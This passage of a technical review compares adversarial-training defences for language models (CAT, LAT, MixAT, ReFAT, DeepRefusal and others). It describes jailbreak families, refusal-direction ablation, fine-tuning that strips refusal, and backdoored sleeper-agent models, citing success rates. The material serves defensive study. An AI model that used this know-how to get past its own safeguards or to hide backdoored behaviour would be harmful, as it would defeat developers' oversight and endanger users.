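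Attack success rates have more room to fall under the HarmBench judge, up to 17.7 points for PAIR. The estimates are also less certain, with a standard error of 9.5 points for prefilling. The choice of judge also affects how R2D2 compares with training with embedding perturbations. Under StrongREJECT, PAIR succeeded 6.5% of the time against R2D2, about twice its rate against embedding-perturbation training. Under the HarmBench judge, the two rates were nearly equal, at 18.0% and 17.7%.

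In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) retrained several models with CAT and with Sheshadri and colleagues' public code for latent adversarial training, then ran the same attacks on all of them. On Llama 3 8B, PAIR succeeded on 37.5% of requests after latent adversarial training and 70.0% after CAT. On Qwen 2.5 14B, the rates were 42.5% and 72.5%. GCG, however, succeeded more often after latent adversarial training, with 17.5% against 7.5% after CAT on Llama and 27.5% against 5.0% on Qwen.

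This fits the idea that deeper perturbations help more against changes in meaning, while embedding perturbations help more against strange tokens. However, the two methods also differ in training data, away loss and number of training steps, and the rates come from 40 requests. On Zephyr 7B, CAT resisted every attack better than latent adversarial training with the divergence penalty did. When latent adversarial training instead used supervised fine-tuning on harmless data, the model's MMLU score fell to 22.9%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions.

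Configuration seems to matter about as much as the choice of method. Dékány and colleagues could not reproduce the robustness of the Llama 3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released, even with the public code. At least one of their attacks succeeded on 67.5% of requests to their own version and 40.0% of requests to the released one. On this evidence, latent perturbations may improve on embedding perturbations for some models and attacks, but nobody can yet say how much of the published gains comes from them.

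### Adding rewritten prompts: MixAT

Both methods search around the plain request. A fluent rewriting of the request may lie far outside that neighbourhood, however well the search works. MixAT therefore moves the starting point. It takes a harmful request, has a language model rewrite it, and then lets the adversary perturb the embeddings of the rewritten version. If $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of rewritings, the adversary can choose from

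$$\mathcal{N}_{\text{MixAT}}(x)=\{x'+\delta\;:\;x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\}.$$

Here $x'+\delta$ means the embeddings of $x'$ plus the perturbation. The rewritings come from PAP, an attack with 40 strategies for making a request more persuasive. By default, half of the training batches start from rewritten requests and half from plain ones. The plain ones matter because a model trained on too many rewritten requests can get worse at refusing plain ones.

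To see whether the combination matters, Dékány and colleagues trained two simpler versions. PAP-AT uses the rewritten requests with no perturbation. DualAT alternates between rewritten requests and perturbed plain requests, but never perturbs a rewritten one. On Zephyr 7B, they obtained these success rates:

| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Best-of-all, seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
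| CAT | 25.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% |
| PAP-AT | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% |
| DualAT | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG prompts | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

PAP-AT, which trains on rewritten requests, protects against rewriting attacks but leaves GCG with a success rate of 55.0%. CAT, which trains on embedding perturbations, protects against GCG but leaves the model vulnerable to rewriting attacks. DualAT gets most of the benefit by training on both rewritten requests and embedding perturbations. Perturbing the rewritten requests lowers the best-of-all rate further, from 22.5% to 15.0%, a difference of three requests out of 40. On Llama 3 8B, the same change lowered the rate from 37.5% to 25.0%.

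The attacks also need to be updated as the model changes during training. When Dékány and colleagues generated all of them in advance against the original Llama 3 8B, the best-of-all rate after training was 52.5% instead of 25.0%. This supports distinguishing adversarial training from fine-tuning on a fixed collection of attacks.

MixAT's advantage over CAT is less consistent for attack families that were absent from training. PAP was in the training data, and PAIR and TAP also use a language model to rewrite the request, so only their particular methods were new. GCG belongs to a different family, which the default version of MixAT was not trained on, and MixAT did not consistently improve on CAT against it. GCG succeeded equally often against both on Zephyr and Qwen 2.5 14B, more often against MixAT on Llama 3 8B (22.5%, compared with 7.5% for CAT), and less often against MixAT on Qwen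 2.5 32B (7.5%, compared with 12.5%). Most of the improvement over CAT seems to come from adding a second attack family to training.

### A theory of why embedding perturbations help

None of these experiments explains why training a model on embeddings that correspond to no real token should help it resist prompts made of real tokens. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, study this question in a much simpler model for which they can solve the training problem mathematically.

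In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. In this setting, a prompt contains $N$ pairs of an input $x_i$ and a number $y_i=w^\top x_i$, followed by a new input $x_q$. The weights $w$ change from prompt to prompt, so the model must infer them from the examples to predict $y_q=w^\top x_q$. The model is a single attention layer without the softmax function, preceded by an embedding matrix $W^E$ that turns each input into a vector $W^Ex_i$.

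During training, an adversary moves the embedding of each example by up to $\epsilon$ to make the prediction worse. During testing, the attacker may move only the last $M$ inputs, each by up to $\rho$, before the model embeds them. These last examples stand in for an adversarial suffix. CAT also uses different kinds of perturbation in training and testing.

The simplest case shows what the training does. With one-dimensional inputs of variance 1, many examples and an embedding that multiplies each input by $a$, Fu and Wang's solution reduces to approximately

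$$\hat{y}_q=\frac{a^2}{a^2+\epsilon^2}\Big(\frac1N\sum_i y_ix_i\Big)x_q.$$

The average in brackets is the model's estimate of $w$, which the attacker tries to distort. The fraction in front reduces the estimate's effect. With $a=1$, the fraction is 1 without adversarial training, one half at $\epsilon=1$ and one tenth at $\epsilon=3$. An attack on the last few examples therefore does less damage, but the correct examples also have less influence. In this case the model is more robust only because it relies less on the prompt, much as the earlier toy model's refusals depended less on the user's request.

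For the general case, Fu and Wang prove an upper limit on the error under attack:

$$\text{error}\;\le\;\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1).$$

The singular values $\sigma_i$ of the embedding matrix measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. The symbol $\mathcal{O}$ omits constant factors. Since $\epsilon$ is in the denominator, a larger perturbation in training gives a lower limit. Fu and Wang conclude that this explains why CAT protects against jailbreaks.

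The proof does not fully support that conclusion. It gives only an upper bound on the error, so the actual error need not fall when the bound does. The bound's constant term remains however large $\epsilon$ becomes, and the singular values belong to the trained matrix, so they may also change with $\epsilon$. The derivation assumes a particular starting point for the parameters and replaces the training loss with a larger one that is easier to minimise. It also requires the embedding to have no more dimensions than the input, which is a mild condition because language models have far more tokens than embedding dimensions.

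The bigger problem is that the attacker in the theory changes inputs by tiny amounts, while a real one replaces whole tokens. The embedding matrix turns a tiny input change into a limited change in the embedding, but replacing a token usually causes a much larger one. Two embeddings of equal length that point in unrelated directions are about 1.4 lengths apart, while CAT typically trains on perturbations of 5% to 10% of the average length, so most substitutions would fall far outside that range. The theory also doesn't include refusals or a target harmful answer, and its adversary perturbs only the input embeddings. It helps explain why robustness could carry over from embeddings to inputs, but it doesn't establish that this happens in language models or explain what perturbing deeper layers adds.

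The bound does suggest an experiment. Suppose an embedding matrix has singular values 1 and 3 and $\epsilon=1$. The part of the bound that depends on them is $(1+81)/(1+1)=41$. If both values were 2, it would be $(16+16)/(16+1)\approx1.9$. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty to CAT for unequal singular values,

$$\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2,$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is their average and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. They call the result ER-CAT. They tested it on six models with 100 harmful requests and six attacks, trying each jailbreak prompt five times and averaging the results. The table shows the mean success rate across the attacks. The win rate measures usefulness as the share of answers to ordinary instructions that a judge prefers to those of an older OpenAI model, after a correction for length.

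| Model | Attack success: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Win rate: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
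| Gemma 2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

CAT lowered the average attack success rate on all six models, which adds to the evidence that training on embedding perturbations protects against text attacks. The evidence for the new penalty is weaker. Compared with CAT, ER-CAT left Vicuna and Mistral more useful but slightly easier to attack. It made Llama 2 and Qwen more robust but slightly less useful. On average, it made Llama 3.1 and Gemma both less robust and less useful, and the loss of usefulness on Llama 3.1 was large.

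Fu and Wang also lowered the weight of the loss on harmful requests, from 0.5 in CAT to 0.1 in ER-CAT. A lower weight alone should make a model more useful and less robust, which is what happened to Vicuna and Mistral. When they varied $\beta$ from 0.2 to 1 on Vicuna and Qwen, neither robustness nor usefulness followed a clear trend. They suggest that the optimiser rescales the gradients and so hides the effect of $\beta$. To separate the effects of the two changes, they would need to compare models trained with and without the penalty at the same weight.

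## Is the harmful behaviour removed or suppressed?

When a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, training may have removed its ability to do so, or only suppressed the behaviour and left the ability intact. Suppressed behaviour can return when an attacker finds an untested prompt or when someone with a copy of the model tampers with it.

To test whether harmful behaviour has been removed or only suppressed, researchers disturb the model and check whether the behaviour comes back. Ordinary harmful prompts can't distinguish the two, because the model refuses them in both cases.

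| Test | What researchers do | Sign of mere suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Editing activations | Delete the internal signal that accompanies refusal | The model writes the harmful answer |
| Unknown trigger | Plant a behaviour that a secret phrase switches on, run safety training without the phrase, then enter it | The phrase still works |
| Retraining | Fine-tune on far too few examples to teach the lost skill | The skill returns |

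If the harmful behaviour comes back during a test, training had only suppressed it, but a behaviour that doesn't come back hasn't necessarily been removed, because the test may have left the suppression intact.

### The refusal direction

The activation test relies on a finding from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024). In the chat models studied, refusal depends largely on one direction in the residual stream. Deleting that direction makes a model answer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

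To compute the direction, researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average the activations for each set, and subtract:

$$r^{(l)}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}}h^{(l)}(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}}h^{(l)}(x).$$

Researchers usually take the activation $h^{(l)}(x)$ at the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole request. Averaging cancels out most of what is specific to individual requests and leaves the consistent differences between the two sets, which may include topic and style as well as the model's tendency to refuse. Each combination of layer and token position gives a candidate direction, and researchers keep the one that best switches refusal on and off.

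Deleting the direction from an activation $h$ is called ablation. With $\hat r$ for the direction scaled to length 1,

$$h' = h-\hat r\,(\hat r^\top h).$$

Suppose activations have only two numbers. Two harmful requests give (4, 1) and (6, 3), with an average of (5, 2), and two harmless ones give (1, 1) and (1, 3), with an average of (1, 2). The difference between the averages is (4, 0), so the refusal direction is the first axis. Ablation sets the first number to zero, which turns the harmful activation (6, 3) into (0, 3). But harmless requests have a 1 in the first place, so the result resembles neither kind of request. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) therefore replace the first number with its harmless average, which gives (1, 3). In early trials, setting the component to zero had noticeably damaged the models'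 performance.

Ablation requires access to the model's internals, so a chatbot user can't do it. It is still informative about text attacks, because many seem to have a similar effect. Yu and colleagues studied successful jailbreaks made from HarmBench requests using GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN or hand-written templates. On average, each attack moved the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When the researchers reset the refusal component to its usual value for undisguised harmful requests, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working.

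That experiment shows that the jailbreaks can't succeed while the refusal component stays high, but not that lowering the component is all they do. A high refusal component makes a model refuse even harmless requests, so restoring it would probably block a jailbreak that also worked in other ways.

### How latent adversarial training changes the direction

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared three versions of Llama 2 7B Chat. The first had only Meta's original safety fine-tuning. They trained the second with perturbed embeddings and the third with perturbed activations at layer 4, using the code and the untargeted adversary of Casper and colleagues.

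They paired 100 harmful requests from AdvBench with 100 harmless ones from Alpaca and subtracted the activations within each pair. They then applied singular value decomposition to the differences. This method finds the direction that accounts for the largest share of the differences, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of what is left, and so on.

| Version of Llama 2 7B Chat | Share of the first component | Share of the second component |
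|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 49.4% | 4.8% |
| Embedding perturbations | 43.8% | 4.8% |
| Latent perturbations | about 54% | about 20% |

Abbas and colleagues expected latent perturbations to spread refusal over many directions. They concluded that the training had instead concentrated it, because two components now accounted for about 74% of the differences. However, the first component grew only slightly and most of the change was in the second, so the result could equally mean that the model went from one important direction to two. The components also reflect more than refusal, because AdvBench and Alpaca requests differ in subject and wording too.

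The ablation results are more direct evidence. Abbas and colleagues computed each model's refusal direction at layer 14 and deleted it at every layer and token. They also deleted directions computed from a different version of the model. The table shows how many of 520 harmful requests each model still refused.

| Model under test | Its own direction deleted | Ordinary model's direction deleted | LAT model's direction deleted |
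|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding perturbations | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| Latent perturbations | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

Abbas and colleagues stress that the LAT model did worst when they deleted each model's own direction, but it trailed the ordinary model by only 3.5 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance with 520 requests. The embedding-trained model did much better in this test, mainly because deleting its own direction was a weak attack. Deleting the ordinary model's direction from it was more effective, and deleting the LAT model's direction was more effective still.

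An attacker would use whichever direction works best, and in these tests the LAT model's direction worked best against all three models. With it deleted, the LAT model still had the highest refusal rate. Its 6.1-point lead over the ordinary model is unlikely to be chance, though its lead over the embedding-trained model could be. So latent perturbations made this model slightly harder to break by ablation, but they also produced the most damaging direction. None of the models came close to passing the test, since each answered more than four-fifths of the harmful requests after that direction was deleted.

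### Targeted training under the same test

Abbas and colleagues did not test the targeted method of Sheshadri and colleagues, but two other groups tested it on Llama 3 8B while developing their own defences. Yu and colleagues, who developed ReFAT, used the model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who introduced DeepRefusal in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, deleted both the trained model's own direction and the original model's. The table gives attack success rates.

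| Training of Llama 3 8B | Yu and colleagues: direction removed | Xie and colleagues: own direction removed | Xie and colleagues: original model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Refusal training | 50.8% | 83.5% | 70.8% |
| R2D2 | 43.9% | not tested | not tested |
| CAT | 36.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Circuit breaking | not tested | 1.2% | 48.0% |
| Targeted LAT | 45.0% | 91.0% | 87.5% |
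| ReFAT | 10.4% | not tested | not tested |
| DeepRefusal | not tested | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The two groups' percentages differ widely even for the untrained model. They used different test requests and judges, and Yu and colleagues put the harmless average back after the deletion. In both studies, though, targeted LAT helped little against this deletion, lowering the success rate by 8.3 points in one and 1.5 in the other. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, the same LAT model resisted every prefilled answer and all but 2% of GCG attacks. Yet it wrote harmful answers to nine requests in ten after they deleted one direction, so training had suppressed this model's harmful answers rather than removed them.

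Latent adversarial training may have given so little protection against ablation because its adversary was limited. During training, the adversary could change activations in only four layers, only at the prompt's positions, and only by a bounded amount. Ablation can act on every layer and while the model generates its answer, and it removes the whole component, whatever its size. Nobody has shown that this difference explains the result, but training against a less restricted adversary would be a natural thing to try.

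The results for circuit breaking depend heavily on which direction the tester deletes. Deleting the trained model's own direction had almost no effect, so a tester who tried only that would have judged the defence sound. Deleting the original model's direction raised the success rate to 48.0%. The pattern was reversed on Llama 2 7B, where the success rate was 66.0% after deleting the trained model's own direction and 7.9% after deleting the original model's.

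### Training with the direction removed

If jailbreaks work largely by weakening the refusal component, a developer can skip the adversary's search and simply remove the component during training.

ReFAT, the method of Yu and colleagues, recomputes the refusal direction every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. While training the model to refuse, it subtracts the difference of means from the activations on some harmful requests. In the two-number example, this moves the average harmful activation from (5, 2) to (1, 2), which is the average harmless activation, so the model has to learn to refuse based on some other sign that the request is harmful. ReFAT does not alter activations on harmless requests or when the finished model is in use.

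Yu and colleagues argue that this approximates the worst possible perturbation. They compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions of the same length, and in the last few layers it was among the most damaging. This is weak evidence, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions has almost no effect on any particular behaviour. A gradient search might find a much more damaging perturbation.

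With the refusal direction removed, ReFAT lowered the attack success rate from 85.6% to 21.1% on Mistral 7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% on Gemma 7B, and it had also lowered the rate on Llama 3. Against text attacks on Llama 3, it did better than LAT on PAIR (11.5% against 20.7%) and worse on GCG (13.3% against 9.1%). Some of the remaining GCG successes came from suffixes that led the model to answer in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues suspect that the refusal direction doesn't capture refusal well in those cases because they computed it from standard English instructions.

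DeepRefusal, the method of Xie and colleagues, computes one direction in advance and keeps it fixed. During training, it picks each layer with a probability of one half, and within the chosen layers it deletes the direction at each token with a probability of one half. Some of the training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, after which the model has to refuse. Xie and colleagues tested the two ingredients separately on Llama 3 8B:

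| Training | GCG | Prefilled answer | Own direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful openings only | 50.0% | 3.0% | 77.7% |
| Ablation only | 50.0% | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Both | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Each ingredient protected against the attack it imitates and did little against the other. Neither was enough alone against GCG, which was absent from training, but together they nearly stopped it. This is the most interesting result in the paper, because the developers did not train for it directly. Resistance to ablation is less impressive in ReFAT and DeepRefusal, because they trained under ablation and so ablation was not a held-out test for them. Their low figures in that column show that the training worked as intended, but are little evidence of resistance to other edits to the activations.

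The two groups disagree about whether to update the direction during training. When Xie and colleagues recomputed it, as ReFAT does, attacks that removed the direction from the finished model succeeded 75.8% of the time. Yu and colleagues reported 10.4% for ReFAT on the same base model. Xie and colleagues found that the recomputed directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal, so the result may depend on details such as how many requests are averaged to compute each direction.

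Training with the refusal direction removed can also leave a model whose refusals depend on a new single direction. Xie and colleagues trained one version of Llama 3 with both probabilities lowered from 0.5 to 0.3. Deleting the original model's refusal direction then succeeded on only 11.1% of requests, but deleting the direction recomputed from the trained model succeeded on 73.5%. Even with both probabilities at 0.5, DeepRefusal on Llama 2 7B blocked every attack that used the original direction, while attacks that used the recomputed one succeeded on 36.9% of requests. Testing only the original direction would have missed this weakness in both models.

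*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that aims to give a model several independent ways of refusing, any of which would suffice if an attack disabled the others. After each round of training, the method's developers look for the direction that the model now uses to refuse. In the next round, they disable all the directions found so far, so the model can only learn to refuse by using a different one.

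LATPC (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*) is more selective about what it removes. Its training stage subtracts harmless activations from harmful ones, pair by pair, and keeps the dimensions in which the difference varies least between pairs, on the assumption that a steady difference is a more reliable sign of harm. It then subtracts the average difference in those dimensions only. Robustness improved as Yi and colleagues included more dimensions, up to about 80% of them, so the best setting left out only about a fifth. Low variance is also an imperfect guide, because a dimension that barely responds to anything will vary little too.

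Most of the reported gains for LATPC include the effect of a second stage, which adjusts activations while the model is in use to reduce over-refusal. Yi and colleagues report results for the training stage alone on one attack, which searches at random for tokens to add to a prompt template. Training cut the attack's success rate from 94.3% to 10.7% on Mistral 7B and from 24.5% to zero on Gemma 7B. On Llama 3 8B, the rate fell only from 91.8% to 67.9%, and adding the second stage lowered it to 13.8%. Targeted LAT reached 12.9% on the same test without a second stage, so these results give little evidence that the selective version of ablation trains a more robust Llama 3.

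ReFAT, DeepRefusal and LATPC's training stage all teach the model to give a safe answer when the usual signal is missing. None of them has an away loss or any other term that lowers the probability of a specified harmful answer. They are designed to make suppression harder to undo, so a good score on the ablation test is not evidence that the model has lost the ability to write the harmful text.

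### Backdoors with an unknown trigger

The trigger of a backdoor, or trojan, can be any phrase, so a developer who doesn't know it has almost no chance of including it in the training data. This makes backdoors a demanding test of whether latent perturbations can bring out a behaviour that no available prompt does.

Sheshadri and colleagues used five language models that other researchers had backdoored. The models normally gave helpful and harmless answers, but they also helped with harmful requests when a prompt contained the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues assumed that a developer knows roughly what the backdoor does but not what triggers it. They trained on Anthropic's preferred and rejected answers, without triggers or any of the backdoored models' own harmful answers.

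The baseline used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a preference loss, with no adversary. The LAT version added an adversary that acted at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 and minimised the same loss with the two answers swapped. A separate reward model, which other researchers had trained to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, scored the results. Higher scores are better, but the scale has no natural unit.

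| Trigger | With trigger: before training | With trigger: DPO | With trigger: DPO and LAT | Without trigger: DPO and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

DPO alone weakened three of these backdoors somewhat and ILoveAppleJuice hardly at all, and all four scores stayed negative. On the fifth model, whose trigger was CalatheaOrnata, it made the backdoor stronger. Adding LAT greatly improved every score. Sheshadri and colleagues also repeated the training with approximate triggers that a red team had reconstructed. For CalatheaOrnata, the score was −12.7 with DPO alone and 2.4 with DPO and LAT, so knowing the approximate trigger helped much less than training with the adversary.

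The last column of the table suggests that the backdoors were not completely removed. If they had been, adding a trigger to a prompt should hardly change the quality of the answers. But the score dropped by 1.1 to 1.6 points for three of the triggers and by 3.9 for ILoveAppleJuice. A strange phrase in a prompt could make the answers slightly worse anyway, but that is unlikely to explain the drop for ILoveAppleJuice.

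Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the "sleeper agent" problem. The name comes from *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) built models that behaved harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that adversarial training sometimes strengthened that backdoor instead of removing it. Their own results are encouraging but don't justify such a broad claim. They tested one kind of backdoor, in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They also knew what kind of behaviour to aim for, whereas a developer who doesn't know what a hidden behaviour looks like can't give a targeted adversary the right target.

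Casper and colleagues had tried the harder task of removing trojans with an untargeted adversary and no knowledge of the behaviour. They planted eight trojans in each of their models, then trained on clean data with latent perturbations, input-level perturbations or random noise. For image trojans triggered by a small pasted patch, latent perturbations improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness 68% more than input perturbations did. The advantage was only 1.5% when the trigger was a natural feature of the picture, and 1.0% for the classifier of passages about injuries.

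The trojans in Llama 2 7B Chat were keywords that made the model write a nonsensical string. Casper and colleagues found that latent perturbations removed these trojans better when they trained on Anthropic's data, but embedding perturbations removed the same trojans better when they trained on BeaverTails. With some settings and stopping points, training entrenched the trojan, and the model assigned the nonsensical string a higher probability than before. This happened with random noise as well as with latent and embedding perturbations, so the perturbations don't have to be adversarial to have this effect.

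Giving the adversary a target probably explains part of the difference between the two papers' results. In the later experiments, the adversary pushed the model toward harmful answers, which are close to the behaviour the backdoors triggered. In the earlier ones, it only pushed the model away from the right answer, so nothing steered it toward a nonsensical string. The papers also differ in training loss, number of perturbed layers and type of trojan, and neither compares targeted and untargeted adversaries on the same backdoor. Whatever the explanation, entrenchment is a practical danger because a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether training has strengthened the backdoor.

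### Relearning from two examples

Retraining tests are easiest to interpret for unlearning, which aims to make a model forget something. Sheshadri and colleagues ran two sets of unlearning experiments.

In one experiment, Llama 2 7B Chat was trained to forget the Harry Potter books, and its answers were scored for familiarity with them. The attempts to recover this knowledge used questions in Spanish, jailbreak prompts, and prompts containing summaries or extracts of the books. The model trained with latent perturbations showed less familiarity in every case. With a summary in the prompt, it scored 0.039, compared with 0.116 for the same method without perturbations and 0.575 for the original model. Its MMLU score was 1.7 points lower than that of the version trained without perturbations.

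In the other, they tried to remove potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from Zephyr 7B, using two existing methods. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of texts on the unwanted subject. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) trains the model to turn its activations on such texts into a fixed random vector while keeping its activations on other texts the same. They ran both methods with and without latent perturbations and tested the models on multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%.

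Then they retrained each model on just two examples from the texts it was supposed to forget. They repeated these examples up to 20 times, tested the model after 5, 10 and 20 steps, and recorded its best score.

| Method and subject | Original model | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, biology | 62.5% | 37.4% | 63.0% |
| Gradient ascent with LAT, biology | 62.5% | 26.9% | 55.4% |
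| RMU, cybersecurity | 43.2% | 28.4% | 35.0% |
| RMU with LAT, cybersecurity | 43.2% | 24.4% | 31.0% |

Two examples can't teach a model enough biology to answer hundreds of varied questions. The model's score in the first row returned to slightly above its original level, so gradient ascent had removed essentially nothing. Latent perturbations, in the second row, did not do much better. They brought the score down almost to guessing, as if the model had completely forgotten the material, but 20 steps of training restored most of it.

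Averaged over both methods and subjects, retraining closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and the original model without LAT, and 59.9% with it. These percentages somewhat overstate the difference in relearning, because LAT lowers the score further to begin with, which widens the gap. In biology, the gradient ascent model regained 25.6 percentage points without LAT and 28.5 with it, and in cybersecurity the RMU model regained 6.6 points in both cases. So LAT did not clearly slow relearning in absolute terms, but it did leave the models with lower scores after retraining, which is what matters for misuse. With three training runs per method, some of these differences are within the margin of error.

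Sheshadri and colleagues retrained only the unlearned models, not the ones they had made resistant to jailbreaks, though fine-tuning is an obvious threat to those too. Arditi and colleagues disabled refusal in the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct in about ten minutes on a single A100 by fine-tuning it on harmful requests with compliant answers. They note that good examples take real effort to assemble, but the rejected column of the LAT dataset now contains thousands. Xie and colleagues explicitly exclude fine-tuning attacks from their study of DeepRefusal, so its strong results under ablation do not show that a model would stay safe if an attacker could change its parameters.

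### The claim about circuitry

Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesised that LAT removes the "neural circuitry" behind harmful behaviour, meaning the parts of the network that produce it. They say their results "support but do not yet confirm" this. Their caution is justified because the experiments measured only what the models wrote, not how the networks produced it. The results support the hypothesis for some of the behaviours but not for others.

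The backdoor results are the best evidence for removal, because the triggers lost most of their effect even though the adversary had no access to them. LAT may have broken the link between the trigger and the harmful answers without affecting the model's ability to write such answers. Since the backdoor consists of that link, breaking it may be all a developer wants.

The unlearning results mostly suggest suppression. If LAT had removed the circuitry for answering biology questions, two examples could not have restored it. For refusal, later ablation tests by other groups are even harder to reconcile with removal, because deleting one direction from a LAT-trained Llama 3 restored harmful answers.

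A more decisive experiment would compare a LAT-trained model with one that had never seen the dangerous material. If LAT had removed the knowledge, both models would need about the same number of examples to learn it. The fewer examples the LAT-trained model needed, the more of the knowledge it must have kept.

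## Attack families that still succeed

If latent adversarial training mostly suppresses harmful answers, some prompts should still bring them out. The developers of the best-known LAT model tested it with six attacks, and later studies have tested other families. Hu and colleagues tested repeated sampling and inpainting, and Chen and colleagues tested translation and code-style encoding. Li, Han and colleagues (*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, 2024) had experienced testers try to talk the models into complying.

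The table collects their results for Llama 3 8B Instruct and those for three close alternatives. CAT perturbs token embeddings, and MixAT perturbs the embeddings of a mixture of plain and rewritten requests. Circuit breaking trains a model to redirect the internal representations behind harmful answers, so that it produces a refusal or gibberish instead. A dash means the study did not test that model.

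| Attack family | Untrained | LAT | CAT | Circuit breaking | MixAT | Judge | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request, 1,000 samples | 33% | 1% | 0% | 13% | 1% | StrongREJECT above 0.5 | Hu and colleagues |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 39% | 9% | 4% | 3% | 4% | same | same |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 30% | 15% | 13% | 9% | 3% | same | same |
| Best-of-N, 1,000 variants | 99% | 0% | 0% | 56% | 2% | same | same |
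| Inpainting | 98% | 94% | 88% | 92% | 77% | same | same |
| Best-of-all, five attacks above | 100% | 94% | 88% | 94% | 77% | same | same |
| Translation | score 10.0 | score 4.2 | – | – | – | Average StrongREJECT score, 0 to 100 | Chen and colleagues |
| Code-style encoding | score 22.3 | score 19.2 | – | – | – | same | same |
| Best-of-all, six automated attacks | – | 10.0% | – | 8.3% | – | GPT-4o and a human reviewer | Li and colleagues |
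| Multi-turn conversation with people | – | 75.4% | – | 51.7% | – | Human reviewers, then GPT-4o | same |

None of these studies comes from LAT's developers, but two of the research teams have a stake in the comparison. Hu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues each introduce a rival defence in their paper, and two members of Hu's team also helped develop CAT.

The models also differ from those their developers first described. Hu and colleagues used the released LAT model but retrained CAT with different settings. They replaced its loss on harmless text with a divergence penalty, removed the loss floors and in effect lifted the bound on the perturbation, so that only the number of attack steps limited the adversary. Chen and colleagues trained their own version of targeted LAT on 1,000 each of harmful requests, ordinary conversations and borderline harmless requests.

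### Repetition and optimised suffixes

Hu and colleagues tested the best-of-N attack by making 1,000 variants of each request, scrambling words and changing capitalization and characters. They counted the attack as successful if any variant worked. It succeeded on 99 of 100 requests against the untrained model and on none against the LAT model.

Each request was also sent unchanged and sampled 1,000 times at temperature 1. The judge found harmful answers from the LAT model for only one of the 100 requests. Adversarial training seems to have made the model very unlikely to comply even under repeated sampling, at least when requests are plainly worded.

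Circuit breaking was much less effective than LAT against repeated attempts. It resisted GCG and PAIR slightly better than LAT did, but best-of-N broke it on 56 requests and direct sampling on 13. A developer who tested only GCG and PAIR would have ranked circuit breaking above LAT.

Other groups also found that the LAT model resisted optimised suffixes. GCG succeeded on 9% of requests in tests by Hu and colleagues and on 2.9% in tests by Li and colleagues. MixAT's low rates are weaker evidence of general robustness than they appear, because this version had trained on rewritten requests and some GCG prompts. Best-of-N and inpainting better test how MixAT handles unfamiliar attacks.

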